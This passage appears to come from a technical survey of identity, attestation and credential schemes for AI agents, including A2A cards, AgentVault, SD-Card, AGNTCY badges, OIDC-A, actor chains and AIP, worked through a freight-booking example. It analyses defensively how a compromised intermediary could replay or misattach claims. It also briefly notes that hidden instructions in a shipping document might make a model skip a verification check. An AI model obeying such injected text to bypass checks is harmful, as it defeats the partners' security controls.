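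CapiscIO, a card verifier written in Go, rejected valid cards for a related reason. If a card had no `protocolVersion` or `capabilities`, CapiscIO inserted an empty field before checking the signature. A2A's Python toolkit removes empty fields before signing, so the two programs produced different text. B's card has no `protocolVersion` at the top level and would have failed. The proposed fix was to omit both fields when they are empty, which would make the two programs agree. That is right for `protocolVersion`, but it would violate the detailed rule for `capabilities`, which is a required field and must be kept even when empty.

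The freight company can avoid most of this by publishing a card in which no field holds a default value. B's card would need at least one capability set to `true`, since programs also differ in how they handle an empty `capabilities` object. A false rejection is safer than a false acceptance, but administrators may turn verification off if they see enough false rejections.

### The card stays valid when the model changes

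A valid signature shows that someone with the freight company's signing key published this text. A has to check the server's TLS certificate, as the specification recommends, to find out who answers at the address in the card. Neither check shows which program handles A's order once it reaches the company's network.

If the company switches B from the provider's `model-v4` to a cheaper model, B's address, skills and login method stay the same, so nobody has a reason to edit the card. A rebuilds the same canonical line as before, and the signature passes. The signature check also wouldn't detect a new prompt or new weights for B's document reader. Nor would it detect an intruder on B's server, because the card was finished before the intruder arrived.

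The company could name the model in `description`, and the signature would then cover that name. But A2A doesn't compare the name with the model B uses, so the card would remain valid after the switch even though its description would be false.

A card also has no issue or expiry date. Someone who saved last year's card can serve it again, perhaps because it allows a weaker login method, and A will accept it as long as A trusts the key.

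### How many cards are signed

Nobody appears to have published a count of signed cards. In July 2026, Lumar described card adoption as being in early pilots. It said that cards were standard inside the agent platforms of Microsoft, AWS and Google, and that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, but that cards were "still rare on the open web" and nobody had independently measured their use. Lumar could not identify a public publisher with certainty, though specification.website serves its own card as a worked example.

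Probably few agent cards are signed. AG2's users have to turn on signing and verification separately. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed card with five fields, none of which holds a signature. A signature may also be worthless because its private key is public. Lumar's audit checks for cards whose signing key comes from the published examples in an internet standard.

### AgentVault's attestation address

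With AgentVault, a toolkit and registry for AI agents, a company can declare in the card that its agent runs in a TEE. B's card would gain an entry like this:

```
"capabilities": {
  "teeDetails": {
    "type": "AMD SEV-SNP",
    "attestationEndpoint": "https://b.freight.example/attest",
    "publicKey": (a key associated with B's TEE)
  }
}
```

Only the `type` is required. The other fields give A an address where it may be able to get an attestation document, and a key that may help it check the document. The profile is at version 0.1 and purely declarative. AgentVault's client software doesn't contact the address or use the key, and the profile doesn't define the document's format, so A's developers would have to write the verification themselves for each type of TEE.

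The registry doesn't verify the entry either. A search with `has_tee=true` returns every card that has `teeDetails`, whatever the entry contains, so a company without any TEE could appear in the results by adding one line to its card. AgentVault warns that the entry is no guarantee, but someone who uses the search filter may never read the warning.

Even a genuine attestation document might describe a different copy of B from the one that handles A's orders, because the profile doesn't tie the document to the key used in the call.

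The entry's position in the card can also cause signature checks to fail on signed A2A cards. A2A clients should ignore fields they don't recognise, and a client that rebuilds the card from only the fields it knows will lose `teeDetails`, so the signature will no longer match. Placing the entry in the standard format's `extensions` list, which is meant for such additions, avoids this problem.

### What an attested card would need

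An extension that lets A verify B could look like this. The parameter names are made up, because the specification doesn't define an attestation extension.

```
"extensions": [{
  "uri": "https://freight.example/a2a/attestation/v1",
  "params": {
    "attestationEndpoint": "https://b.freight.example/attest",
    "teeKey": (public half of a key generated in B's TEE),
    "referenceValue": "c07d...",
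    "evaluation": "https://evaluator.example/builds/booking-b-2.4.0"
  }
}]
```

A would use it as follows:

1. A verifies the card's signature and reads the extension.
2. A sends a nonce to the attestation address.
3. B's TEE returns a signed report that contains the nonce and a hash of `teeKey`.
4. A's Verifier checks the hardware's signature, the nonce and the key, then compares the launch measurement with the reference value.
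5. A connects to B and checks that B proves possession of `teeKey` during the TLS handshake.

The last step provides the key binding that AgentVault's profile lacks, as long as the TLS connection doesn't end at a proxy.

A card may stay unchanged for months, but a key generated in a TEE normally disappears when the machine restarts, and 20 copies of B would each have a different key. The company could share one key among the copies, as in the replica design by Novak and Birkholz. Alternatively, the card could contain the key of an issuer that certifies each copy after attesting it. This is easier to run but makes A depend on the issuer again.

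Clients cache agent cards, so a measurement written into a card could be days old when agent A reads it. The card should contain only the address and the key, and A should request a new attestation report with its own nonce.

**The reference value** can go in the card, but caching affects it as well. When the company releases a new build and publishes a new card, a client that still holds the old card will reject the new build. The specification suggests that servers label each card with an `ETag`, which lets clients check whether a file has changed, and derive it from either the card's version number or a hash of its content. If the company uses the version number and changes the reference value without raising it, the `ETag` stays the same and A's software keeps using the old card. Using a hash of the content avoids this.

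A could follow the `evaluation` address to an outside evaluator's signed results for the same build, so it wouldn't have to rely on the freight company's value alone.

### Credentials that an issuer signs for an AI agent

The freight company writes and signs B's card itself. With a verifiable credential, an issuer signs a set of claims about B, and B stores the credential and shows it to whoever asks. If the issuer is independent of the freight company and has checked the claims, A gets a third party's confirmation of them, which the card can't provide.

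Nandakumar and Jennings (2026), in *SD Agent*, apply this idea to agent cards. In their IETF draft, a registry issues B an "SD-Card", a card in which B can hide some of the claims. The registry prepares each hideable claim, such as B's skills, like this:

1. It generates a salt, which is a random string.
2. It puts the salt, the claim's name and the claim's value in a list and encodes the list as text.
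3. It hashes the text with SHA-256 and puts the hash, but not the text, in the token that it signs.

When B contacts A, it sends the signed token and the text of only the claims it wants to reveal. A hashes the text of each claim and checks that the hash appears in the token. B also uses its private key to sign a short proof containing A's name, the time and a hash of everything B has sent. A must reject a proof more than five minutes old.

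Hiding claims is useful if a company doesn't want every visitor to see the full list of what its AI agent can do. The draft also says that recipients can't link B's presentations to one another, which is doubtful because B's identifier, name and public key are always visible, and the identifier has to stay the same in every card the registry issues to B. Two recipients could compare identifiers and see that they had both dealt with B.

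Under the draft's instructions, issuers hash the encoded text of a card's claims but verifiers hash the decoded text, so a verifier that followed them literally would reject every hidden claim. The draft's examples also use the same salt for every claim, although its privacy section relies on a different salt for each. Someone who had seen one claim would know the salt for the others and could test guesses about them.

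Nandakumar and Jennings use the term "agent attestation" to mean only that B can prove possession of its key. The SD-Card has no claim for a measurement. The registry checks B's identity and its right to claim its skills, but the draft does not specify how. In the draft's example, the card is valid for a year, during which the freight company could change B's model many times.

Even so, the format would suit measurements well. B could show the hash of its weights to A and hide it from strangers, who might use it to look up known weaknesses. Without the salt, anyone could find out which popular open model B uses by testing the models' published hashes. The registry would first need an Attestation Result from B's TEE, and its cards would have to last hours instead of a year. Nandakumar and Jennings have since replaced the draft with `draft-nandakumar-agent-sd-card`.

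### AGNTCY's badges

AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds directories and identity tools for AI agents, calls its credential an Agent Badge. It wraps a complete description of the agent, either an A2A card or a definition in AGNTCY's own format, OASF. Following the layout in AGNTCY's *Agent Badge Examples*, B's badge would contain:

```
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "AgentBadge"],
  "issuer": "Freight company",
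  "validFrom": "2026-12-01",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": (B's permanent AGNTCY identifier),
    "badge": (B's agent card)
  },
  "proof": { "proofValue": (the issuer's signature) }
}
```

In AGNTCY's *Sequence Flows*, B's creator issues the badge, not an independent party. The creator generates a key pair, publishes the public key through an AGNTCY server called an Identity Node, and signs the badge with the private key. A then downloads B's description from a directory, finds the matching badge, and verifies its signature with the public key. This proves to A that the creator issued the description, as a signed A2A card also would.

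The badge tracks versions better than a plain card does. AGNTCY's *Verifiable Credentials* explains that every release or patch of an agent gets its own badge under the same permanent identifier, as does each package of the code, such as a container image or a Python package. A badge's description can also include the code's locations and hashing methods, so a badge for version 2.4.0 might contain the hash of B's container image.

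That would make the badge a source of reference values. A could take the expected hash from the badge and compare it with a measurement from B's TEE. Without the TEE, the badge only describes a build that the freight company has released, and B may be running a different one. The badge in AGNTCY's example also contains no key belonging to the running agent, so anyone can copy and present it. A has to authenticate B another way, for instance by its SVID.

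### OpenID Connect for Agents

OpenID Connect is the login system behind many "sign in with" buttons. An identity provider checks who the user is and gives the website an ID token, a JWT with claims about the user. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes claims that describe an AI agent instead. The document is one person's proposal, though its title resembles that of an official standard.

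If B used this system to call C at the customs broker, its token could include:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.freight.example",
  "agent_type": "domain_specific",
  "agent_provider": "freight.example",
  "agent_instance_id": "booking-b-17",
  "agent_model": "model-v4",
  "agent_attestation": {
    "format": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:eat",
    "token": (an EAT from B's TEE)
  }
}
```

Unlike the SD-Card and AGNTCY's badge, this format has a place for a measurement. The attestation can be an EAT or a report directly from a TPM or an Intel chip. C is supposed to verify the attestation's signature, compare its measurements with known-good values, and check the nonce and timestamp. If the EAT used the claims that Messous and colleagues propose, C could receive a hash of the weights of B's document reader.

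However, `agent_model` is required and `agent_attestation` is only recommended, so a token that names a model without any evidence fully complies. Even when both are present, Nagabhushanaradhya doesn't require the EAT to describe the model that `agent_model` names. The freight company's login server signs both claims, so a hurried reader could mistake measurements of the platform for proof that the model's name is correct.

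Another problem is that the nonce in the EAT can't have come from C, because B obtains its ID token before it calls C. C can instead send a nonce to an attestation endpoint, which replies with a verification status, the model's details, a timestamp and a signature. But C's request identifies B only by name, and the reply as described contains no key, so C learns that some instance with that name has passed a check but can't match the result to the connection it is using. Putting B's public key in both the EAT and the ID token would solve this.

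ByWrit, the only issuer known to follow the proposal, leaves out the measurement. Its *Agent Claims* describes support for the agent's type, model, provider and instance identifier, all as plain strings, and lists no attestation claim. ByWrit's usual sign-up process doesn't attach even these strings by default. A rival profile, *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, August 2026), has claims for an AI agent's owner, "trust posture" and compliance screening.

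### A model claim that its designer tells recipients to doubt

*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) defines a similar `agent_model` claim and explains more clearly how far a recipient can rely on it. An "Agent Attester" supplies facts about an AI agent to the authorization server, which issues the access tokens that the agent uses to log in elsewhere. The profile describes three levels of assurance, in which the Attester is the agent platform's own control software, uses evidence from a TEE, or is a party independent of the platform.

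At the first level, a model claim is the platform's statement about itself, and McGuinness forbids recipients from treating it as independently verified. McGuinness chose not to define a standard claim for the level, because the level depends on the authorization server's judgement of the Attester, and a signed claim would make that judgement look like an attested fact. That worry is reasonable, but it means C has to find out the level some other way.

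If the Attester has an EAT from B's TEE, it can pass that EAT to the authorization server. The server uses the EAT for its own policy and never forwards it unchanged, so C receives at most a model name and has to trust the server about the rest.

McGuinness also covers model changes. The claim describes the main model B is set up to use, and it remains true if B sends individual steps to other models. If the company replaces the main model, the Attester must issue new evidence before B gets another token. But tokens that B already holds stay valid until they expire, and B may be able to renew them with the old evidence. The authorization server can't detect when an Attester doesn't issue new evidence as required. McGuinness advises keeping token lifetimes short compared with the time between model upgrades.

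### Withdrawing a credential

Suppose researchers find a backdoor in the weights of B's document reader, and the freight company wants partners to stop accepting credentials for that version of B. What the company can do depends on the format:

| Credential | Measurement | Who vouches for it | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A card | None | The publisher | Stop using the signing key, since cards don't expire |
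| AgentVault's TEE entry | An optional address that may supply one | The publisher, unchecked by AgentVault | Edit the card |
| SD-Card | None | The registry | Wait for expiry, or use a revocation list if the registry keeps one |
| AGNTCY badge | None of the running agent, though possibly a hash of the released code | The agent's creator | Mark the badge as revoked, or wait for expiry if it has a date |
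| OpenID Connect for Agents | Optional | The identity provider for the claims, and the EAT's signer for the measurement | Wait for expiry, or have recipients ask whether the token is still valid |
| OAuth AI Agent Instance Profile | Optional, and visible only to the authorization server | The Agent Attester | Revoke the instance, or wait for expiry |

Retiring a card's signing key makes every other card signed with that key fail as well. The company can prepare by adding a second signature, made with a new key, to the cards it wants to keep. Partners who hold cached copies or have stored the old key may still accept B's card until they refresh both.

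AGNTCY's method is the most precise. Its *vc.proto*, which defines the fields of its credentials, includes an irreversible revocation status for each badge. The company could therefore revoke the badge for version 2.4.0 and keep the one for 2.4.1. However, AGNTCY's published verification steps check only the badge's signature, so A's developers would have to add the status check.

*Agent Credentials*, a proposal within the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says that companies express claims about AI agents inconsistently and have no shared classification of the credentials that contain those claims. Every issuer and verifier therefore has to write different code for each partner's format.

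All of these methods depend on someone noticing the problem and acting on it, which the freight company may be unable to do if the change happens at B's model provider.

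## Carrying a claim past the first hop

The credentials described so far let one side of a call check claims about the other. But after A places its order with B, B sends a customs declaration to agent C, which has no connection to A. If the customs broker accepts declarations only for orders placed by a customer's approved software, C needs a reliable claim about A. The manufacturer similarly wants a reliable claim about C, because C receives part of the manufacturer's order data.

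Standards work on this is at an early stage. In August 2026, *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) was still setting out the problem and the requirements for a solution.

### Three ways for C to learn about A

If A runs in a TEE and a Verifier has appraised its Evidence, the simplest option is for B to send C a signed statement that A passed. C then needs no attestation software or reference values for A. But C has to trust B, and an intruder who controls B could send the same statement about a customer that B never checked.

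B could instead forward A's Attestation Result. The Verifier signed it, so B can't change its contents. However, C still relies on B to pair the result with the right declaration. B could keep the result and attach it to an order that A never placed.

To prevent that, A could obtain a result meant for C. C issues a nonce, B passes it to A, and A returns a new result that includes the nonce and C's name. B can't use this result with another broker, or with C a second time. For this to work, A has to be reachable while B is doing the job, and the freight company has to reveal which broker it uses.

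The entries below are deductions from how signatures and nonces work, not test results:

| | B vouches for A | B forwards A's result | A obtains a result for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom C must trust about A's software | B, and whichever Verifier B used | The Verifier that signed the result | The Verifier that signed the result |
| What B can replay or attach to a different request | Any statement, to any request | The same result, to any request, until C considers it too old | Nothing twice, but it can attach the result to the wrong declaration unless A also signs a hash of the order |
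| What privacy A loses | Little, though B decides what to reveal | C sees A's name, key and any software details in the result, perhaps without A's owners knowing | C sees the same details, but A's owners can limit them, and the Verifier may learn that A deals with C |

In all three cases C must also trust the maker of A's TEE hardware.

Signing a hash of the order helps less with AI agents than with simpler software. B's model reads the order and writes a new document, the declaration, so the hash of the order won't match what C receives. To check the declaration against the order, C would need to see the order, which may include delivery plans that the manufacturer doesn't want to share. A could avoid this by separately signing the few facts that customs needs, such as the goods, their value and their destination.

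### Why C can't use the header that A sent to B

In the header design by Reddy and Ritz, A's Evidence contains A's key and the identifier of the proof token for A's call to B. They don't discuss forwarding, but their verification steps show what would happen if B copied the `Workload-Evidence` header into its own request to C:

1. C verifies B's WIT and WPT. Both are valid, since B is the caller.
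2. C sends its Verifier the Evidence, along with the `jti` from B's WPT and the key from B's WIT.
3. The Verifier compares the nonce in the Evidence with that `jti`. B can make them match, because it chooses its own `jti` and can reuse A's.
4. The Verifier compares the key in the Evidence with B's key. They differ, so C rejects the request.

Even if B also sends A's WIT and WPT, so that all the keys and identifiers match, C must refuse the WPT because it is addressed to `https://b.freight.example/bookings` and not to C. Only A can sign a WPT for C's address. Forwarding an EAR fails for the same reasons, since its nonce and key also belong to A's call to B.

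C's developers could drop these checks and treat A's headers as evidence of an earlier request. The headers would then show that the holder of A's key recently sent B a request, but not which one, because the WPT doesn't cover the body. B could take the headers from A's routine order for bolts and attach them to another customer's declaration.

### Three ways for A to learn about C

The same options exist in the other direction, with B passing the claim back in its answer. These entries are also deductions:

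| | B vouches for C | B forwards C's result | C produces a result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom A must trust about C's software | B, and whichever Verifier B used | The Verifier that signed the result | The Verifier that signed the result |
| What B can replay or attach to a different answer | Any statement, to any answer | An old result from C, to work that another broker did | Another broker's work, unless C signs its own output together with A's nonce |
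| What privacy C loses | Little, and B may not even name C | A sees C's name and any software details in the result | A sees the same details, but C's owners can limit them |

If C signs its output, B should pass the signed document to A unchanged. B's model will probably also write a summary for A, and C's signature doesn't cover the summary.

This direction is harder because C already has the order data by the time a result arrives with B's answer. A can reject the answer but can't take the data back, so A's owners need to set their conditions before A sends the order.

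This makes vouching more useful when A has attested B. Suppose B's measured program checks C's Evidence before it sends C anything, and stops if the check fails. A then relies on code that an evaluator can read, not on the freight company's word. C could learn about A the same way, by attesting B and relying on B's code to have checked A. Each service would attest only its neighbour, whose code would extend the check by one hop.

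This is probably the most practical option, but the check has to be in ordinary program code, because hidden instructions in a shipping document might cause a model to skip it. Someone also has to review the code behind B's hash. And a single service that doesn't check its neighbour breaks the chain for every service beyond it.

### Kagenti passes on a user's authority

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demo that carries a claim over several hops, although the claim concerns a user and not software. It uses Kagenti, an open-source project for deploying and managing AI agents on Kubernetes. An employee called Alice asks the AI agent `summarizer-tech` to summarise a document, which leads to these calls:

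| Call | Caller's identity in TLS | What the caller sends about Alice and the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to User Service | None | Alice's login token |
| User Service to Agent Service | `user-service` | Alice has delegated to `summarizer-tech` |
| Agent Service to Document Service | `agent-service` | A token naming `summarizer-tech` and Alice |
| Document Service to policy engine | `document-service` | A query naming Alice and `summarizer-tech` |

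At the Agent Service, a proxy called AuthBridge intercepts the incoming request and sends Alice's login token to Keycloak, an identity server. Keycloak returns a new token that names both Alice and the AI agent. This procedure is OAuth token exchange, an IETF standard (RFC 8693). The Document Service verifies Keycloak's signature, and the policy engine allows access only to documents that both Alice and the AI agent may read.

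Alice's authority therefore reaches the third service, but no attestation does. SPIRE checks the User Service before issuing its certificate, but the Document Service receives only the Agent Service's certificate, which lasts an hour and contains no selectors. In Red Hat's example, the exchanged token contains names and Alice's departments but no measurement.

Even the name in the certificate belongs to a gateway in front of the AI agents, not to the summarizer, although Kagenti can give agents their own SPIFFE IDs in some deployments. A hash of the container image wouldn't identify the summarizer either, because the demo runs one image under several names, such as `summarizer-hr` and `summarizer-tech`, and only the access policy distinguishes them.

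A compromised Agent Service already holds Alice's token and a valid certificate, so it could request any document that Alice and the summarizer are both allowed to read. Red Hat points out that a compromised service can't forge the token and that a stolen token can't get past mutual TLS, but neither protection would stop these requests.

Keycloak could add attestation when it exchanges a token, by checking an Attestation Result for the caller and putting a claim about that result in the new token. The Document Service would still rely on another party to vouch for the caller, but it already trusts Keycloak. According to Kagenti's *Workload Identity and Security*, a contributor has tested replacing the helper programs beside each AI agent with a proxy from the Istio networking project. The proxy's position would matter, because a measurement of the AI agent's container wouldn't cover a separate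 proxy that obtains the agent's tokens.

IETF's *Identity Propagation Context* (2026), another internet-draft, identifies a general limit of token exchange. Services can forward a token that lists earlier callers, but a service in the middle must get a new token from the token server to add its own statement that it verified those callers.

The same draft notes that *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) doesn't specify how a verified identity travels over several hops. In its design, a proxy collects evidence about an AI agent from the operating system and hardware, and an identity server uses that evidence to decide whether to issue a credential. The credential can also name the agent's owner, with a key for each. C could therefore confirm that B belongs to the freight company, but would learn nothing about A.

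### What "transitive" means in the transitive attestation draft

The title of *Transitive Attestation for Sovereign Workloads*, by Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), suggests a way for C to learn about A through B. The draft addresses a different problem, in which a thief copies a workload's key or token and uses it from another machine, perhaps in another country. To prevent this, a workload proves that it is running beside a trusted identity agent, such as a SPIRE Agent. When B calls C, the proof works like this:

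1. B connects to C by mutual TLS. B's certificate includes an extra field with the public key of the identity agent on B's machine.
2. B asks C for a nonce.
3. B writes a short statement containing the nonce, the time and a hash of the TLS exporter value. The exporter value is a secret that only the two ends of a TLS connection can compute.
4. B sends the statement to the identity agent through a local Unix domain socket. The identity agent checks B's process and signs the statement.
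5. B sends the signed statement to C.
6. C verifies the signature with the key from B's certificate, then checks the nonce, the time and the exporter hash against its own connection.

A thief who used B's private key on another machine would fail at the fourth step, because that machine has either no identity agent or one with a different key. A second version, for individual HTTP requests, replaces the exporter hash with a hash of the key that B uses for DPoP, an OAuth proof-of-possession mechanism. The draft doesn't say where C gets the identity agent's key in that version.

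"Transitive" refers to a chain inside one machine, in which the hardware attests the identity agent and the identity agent attests B. Krishnan and colleagues call this direction "North-South" and calls between services "East-West", and they leave East-West calls to a companion draft. C couldn't use a proof that A made for its call to B, because C can't compute the exporter value of a connection between A and B.

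This draft doesn't cover the hardware end of the chain either. Krishnan and colleagues assume that the identity agent is sound and leave the checking to *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, by Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026), which a version for the IETF's attestation group has since replaced. They also allow ordinary identity agents without hardware backing. The signed statement doesn't indicate which kind of agent signed it, so C would have to find out some other way.

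For confidential VMs, the draft suggests putting the exporter hash directly into the hardware's report. On Intel TDX it names a runtime register for this, which is probably a mistake because every new connection would extend the register, changing a value that recipients compare with a reference. The report's free bytes would work instead.

### Actor chains

The companion draft is *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026). It adds rules to token exchange so that a token can show every service that has acted on a job so far. If A, B and C all used one authorization server, the exchange would go as follows:

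1. A gets a token for calling B. The token lists A as the only actor.
2. A calls B with the token.
3. B returns the token to the server and asks for one addressed to C.
4. The server authenticates B, checks that A's token was meant for B, and issues a new token listing A and then B.
5. B calls C with the new token.

With shortened names, C receives:

```
{
  "aud": "C",
  "actp": "declared-full",
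  "acti": (identifier of this job),
  "sub": (the party the work is for),
  "act": { "sub": "B", "act": { "sub": "A" } }
}
```

The outermost `act` names the latest actor, and the one nested inside it names the previous actor. Red Hat's example swaps the roles, with the AI agent in `sub` and Alice in `act`, so software that follows this draft would treat Alice as acting for the agent.

In reality the three companies have separate authorization servers, so B would also have to exchange its token at the broker's server, which must preserve the chain.

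Under the draft, C can see the whole chain, selected parts of it, or only B. The freight company can use this to hide its customers from the broker, but if C sees only B, C can't base a decision on A.

A chain can also offer two levels of evidence. In a "declared" chain, C relies on the authorization server to have recorded the actors correctly. Prasad and colleagues say this prevents tampering as long as no actor colludes with its own server. That assumption is weak here, because the freight company runs both B and B's server. In a "verified" chain, each actor also signs a proof of its own step, and a running hash links the steps. The freight company would then need A's signature to invent a step by A. But the proofs are mainly for later audits, and unless C checks them during the call, it still relies on the server.

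IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) makes the same criticism of chains that lack signed evidence from earlier hops. A related IETF draft from July 2026 would put a signed proof from each visible actor inside the token. C could then check A's signature directly if C already had a trusted way to find A's key.

C can optionally sign an acknowledgement that it accepted a particular hop, and B could pass this back to A. The acknowledgement would show A that C took the job, but not which software C was running.

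Neither the chain nor the acknowledgement contains a measurement. Prasad and colleagues say their draft covers who acted, while two other drafts cover what was produced and how it was produced. They also leave the integrity of the request's content out of scope, so B could still attach a genuine chain to the wrong declaration. An authorization server could refuse to add an actor that failed attestation. C could then treat the list of names as a list of approved workloads, but it would have to trust that the servers had checked them.

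### Execution context tokens

*Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows*, by Nennemann (2026), records tasks instead of delegations. After each task, an AI agent signs a token with the key from its WIT and sends it along with the next request. B's token for C could contain:

```
{
  "iss": "spiffe://freight.example/booking/b",
  "aud": "spiffe://broker.example/customs/c",
  "iat": (time of issue),
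  "exp": (10 minutes later),
  "jti": (identifier of B's task),
  "exec_act": "prepare_declaration",
  "par": [ (identifier of A's task) ],
  "inp_hash": (hash of A's order),
  "out_hash": (hash of the declaration)
}
```

The `par` list links B's task to the tasks before it. A task can have several parents, so these tokens can show that B combined work from two services, which a simple list of actors can't.

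The optional hashes address a weakness in several earlier designs. C can compare `out_hash` with the declaration it received to detect whether a proxy changed the declaration. If C has A's own token, it can also check, without seeing the order, that the hash of the order A sent matches the hash of the input B reports. Nennemann doesn't describe this second check, but it follows from the definitions of the two hashes.

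It shows only what B claims to have worked from. Nennemann acknowledges that the agent doing the work makes all these claims itself. B could report the hash of A's order but send C an unrelated declaration, or omit a parent task that influenced the result.

The rules on recipients and expiry also make forwarding difficult. C must reject a token that doesn't name it as a recipient, so A would have to know about C when it signs. Tokens should expire after 5 to 15 minutes, so if B spends 20 minutes on the order, A's token will expire before C receives it. A shared log could preserve the earlier records, but the three companies would have to agree on who runs it.

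Like the actor chain, these tokens contain no measurement, though the format allows extra fields. In June 2026 the IETF listed this draft and the transitive attestation draft as individual proposals, not working-group documents. Nennemann's draft expired in August without a second version.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Actor chains need an authorization server at every hop. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a token that B can extend by itself. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) works with A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI agents to call tools. As motivation, Prakash cites a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers in which none had authentication.

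An AIP token for more than one hop is a series of signed blocks. For A's order it could look like this:

```
Block 0   signed by the manufacturer's system
          may book and declare, up to $5.00, two delegations, expires 10:00
Block 1   signed by A, delegating to B
          may book and declare, up to $2.00, purpose "ship order 8841"
Block 2   signed by B, delegating to C
          may declare, up to $0.50, purpose "customs for order 8841"
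Block 3   signed by C
          completed, hash of the result, cost $0.03
```

Each delegation can only narrow the permissions granted by the previous one. C verifies all the signatures and rejects a token in which B has raised the budget, added a permission or extended the expiry time. C needs the manufacturer's public key, which it can fetch from the manufacturer's website, but it doesn't have to contact an authorization server.

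Prakash built the protocol in Python and Rust and tested it on one laptop. The single-hop form, a JWT of 356 bytes, took 0.049 milliseconds to verify in Rust and 0.189 in Python. In the multi-hop form, each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes. With five delegations the token was under 2,500 bytes, and verification took 0.745 milliseconds in Rust and 0.447 in Python. The Rust version was slower here because its library evaluates the token's rules more thoroughly.

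For tool calls over local HTTP, AIP added about 0.2 milliseconds to a baseline of 0.3 milliseconds. In ten runs where one AI agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2,749, or 0.086%. These figures exclude real network delays, but they suggest that checking signatures over several hops takes very little time compared with calling a model.

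The security tests repeated six attacks 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed JWT stopped four of the attacks: using a tool outside the permitted scope, presenting an expired token, using the wrong key, and altering the token. It missed the other two, which were delegating too many times and leaving the purpose blank.

The result shows that the software enforces its own rules, but it is weak evidence of how the software would fare against a determined attacker. Every attack broke a rule that the code explicitly checks, and ordinary JWTs have no rules about delegation depth or purpose. B could also satisfy the purpose rule by writing anything.

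The tests left out the misuse that matters most for a forwarded claim. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't prevent replay before it expires, so B could attach A's delegation to several declarations. Each budget limits a single token, not total spending, so B could also give ten brokers $0.50 each despite its own $2.00 limit. The completion block is C's report on its own work unless B or an outside party checks that work and adds a signature.

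Through AIP's chain, C receives A's own signature on the delegation to B, which it doesn't get in Kagenti. But everyone who receives the token can read the names, budgets and purposes in all the earlier blocks. AIP has no equivalent of the actor chain's partial disclosure.

Prakash criticises A2A's agent cards because nothing attests the identities they declare. AIP ties those identities to keys, but it doesn't attest the software that uses the keys. Prakash concedes that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for fixed infrastructure because it can use hardware attestation.

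### Three one-hour appraisals in a row

Suppose the companies add attestation by vouching. Each service accepts a claim about A that is up to an hour old, then issues its own claim for another hour. An hour is a realistic figure, since it is the certificate lifetime in Red Hat's demo and the token lifetime in the Alibaba draft's example. After C comes D, a port authority's AI agent that releases the goods:

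| Time | What happens | Age of the appraisal of A |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A Verifier appraises A and issues a result valid for one hour | 0 minutes |
| 09:05 | An intruder changes A's prompt | 5 minutes |
| 09:59 | B accepts the result and issues a statement about A, valid for one hour | 59 minutes |
| 10:58 | C accepts B's statement and issues its own, valid for one hour | 1 hour 58 minutes |
| 11:57 | D accepts C's statement and releases the goods | 2 hours 57 minutes |

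B, C and D have all followed the one-hour rule, yet D acts on a state of A from almost three hours earlier. This is a worked deduction, not a reported incident. In general, the greatest possible age is the sum of the periods that the services allow:

`maximum age at D = limit at B + limit at C + limit at D`

The state could be older still, because the Verifier may have appraised a measurement from A's last restart.

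The ages add up only because each service treats the claim about A as new when passing it on. If D only wanted to know about C, it could use C's latest appraisal, which would be at most an hour old. Records of who called whom don't have this problem either, because if A placed an order at nine, that is still true at noon, even though A may be running different software by then.

One remedy is to include the time of the original appraisal in every statement, so that D would see 09:00 and could apply its own limit. Another is to make each statement expire no later than the one it relies on. B's statement would then expire at 10:00, and C would refuse it at 10:58.

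Both remedies fail if B lies about the times, unless C also sees the Verifier's signed result. AIP's rule that a later block can't extend the expiry time would enforce the second remedy. If the manufacturer's system put an attestation claim in block 0 and set the block to expire with the appraisal, neither B nor C could extend that expiry. For a job that takes longer than an hour, B would then have to go back to A for a new appraisal before C could act.
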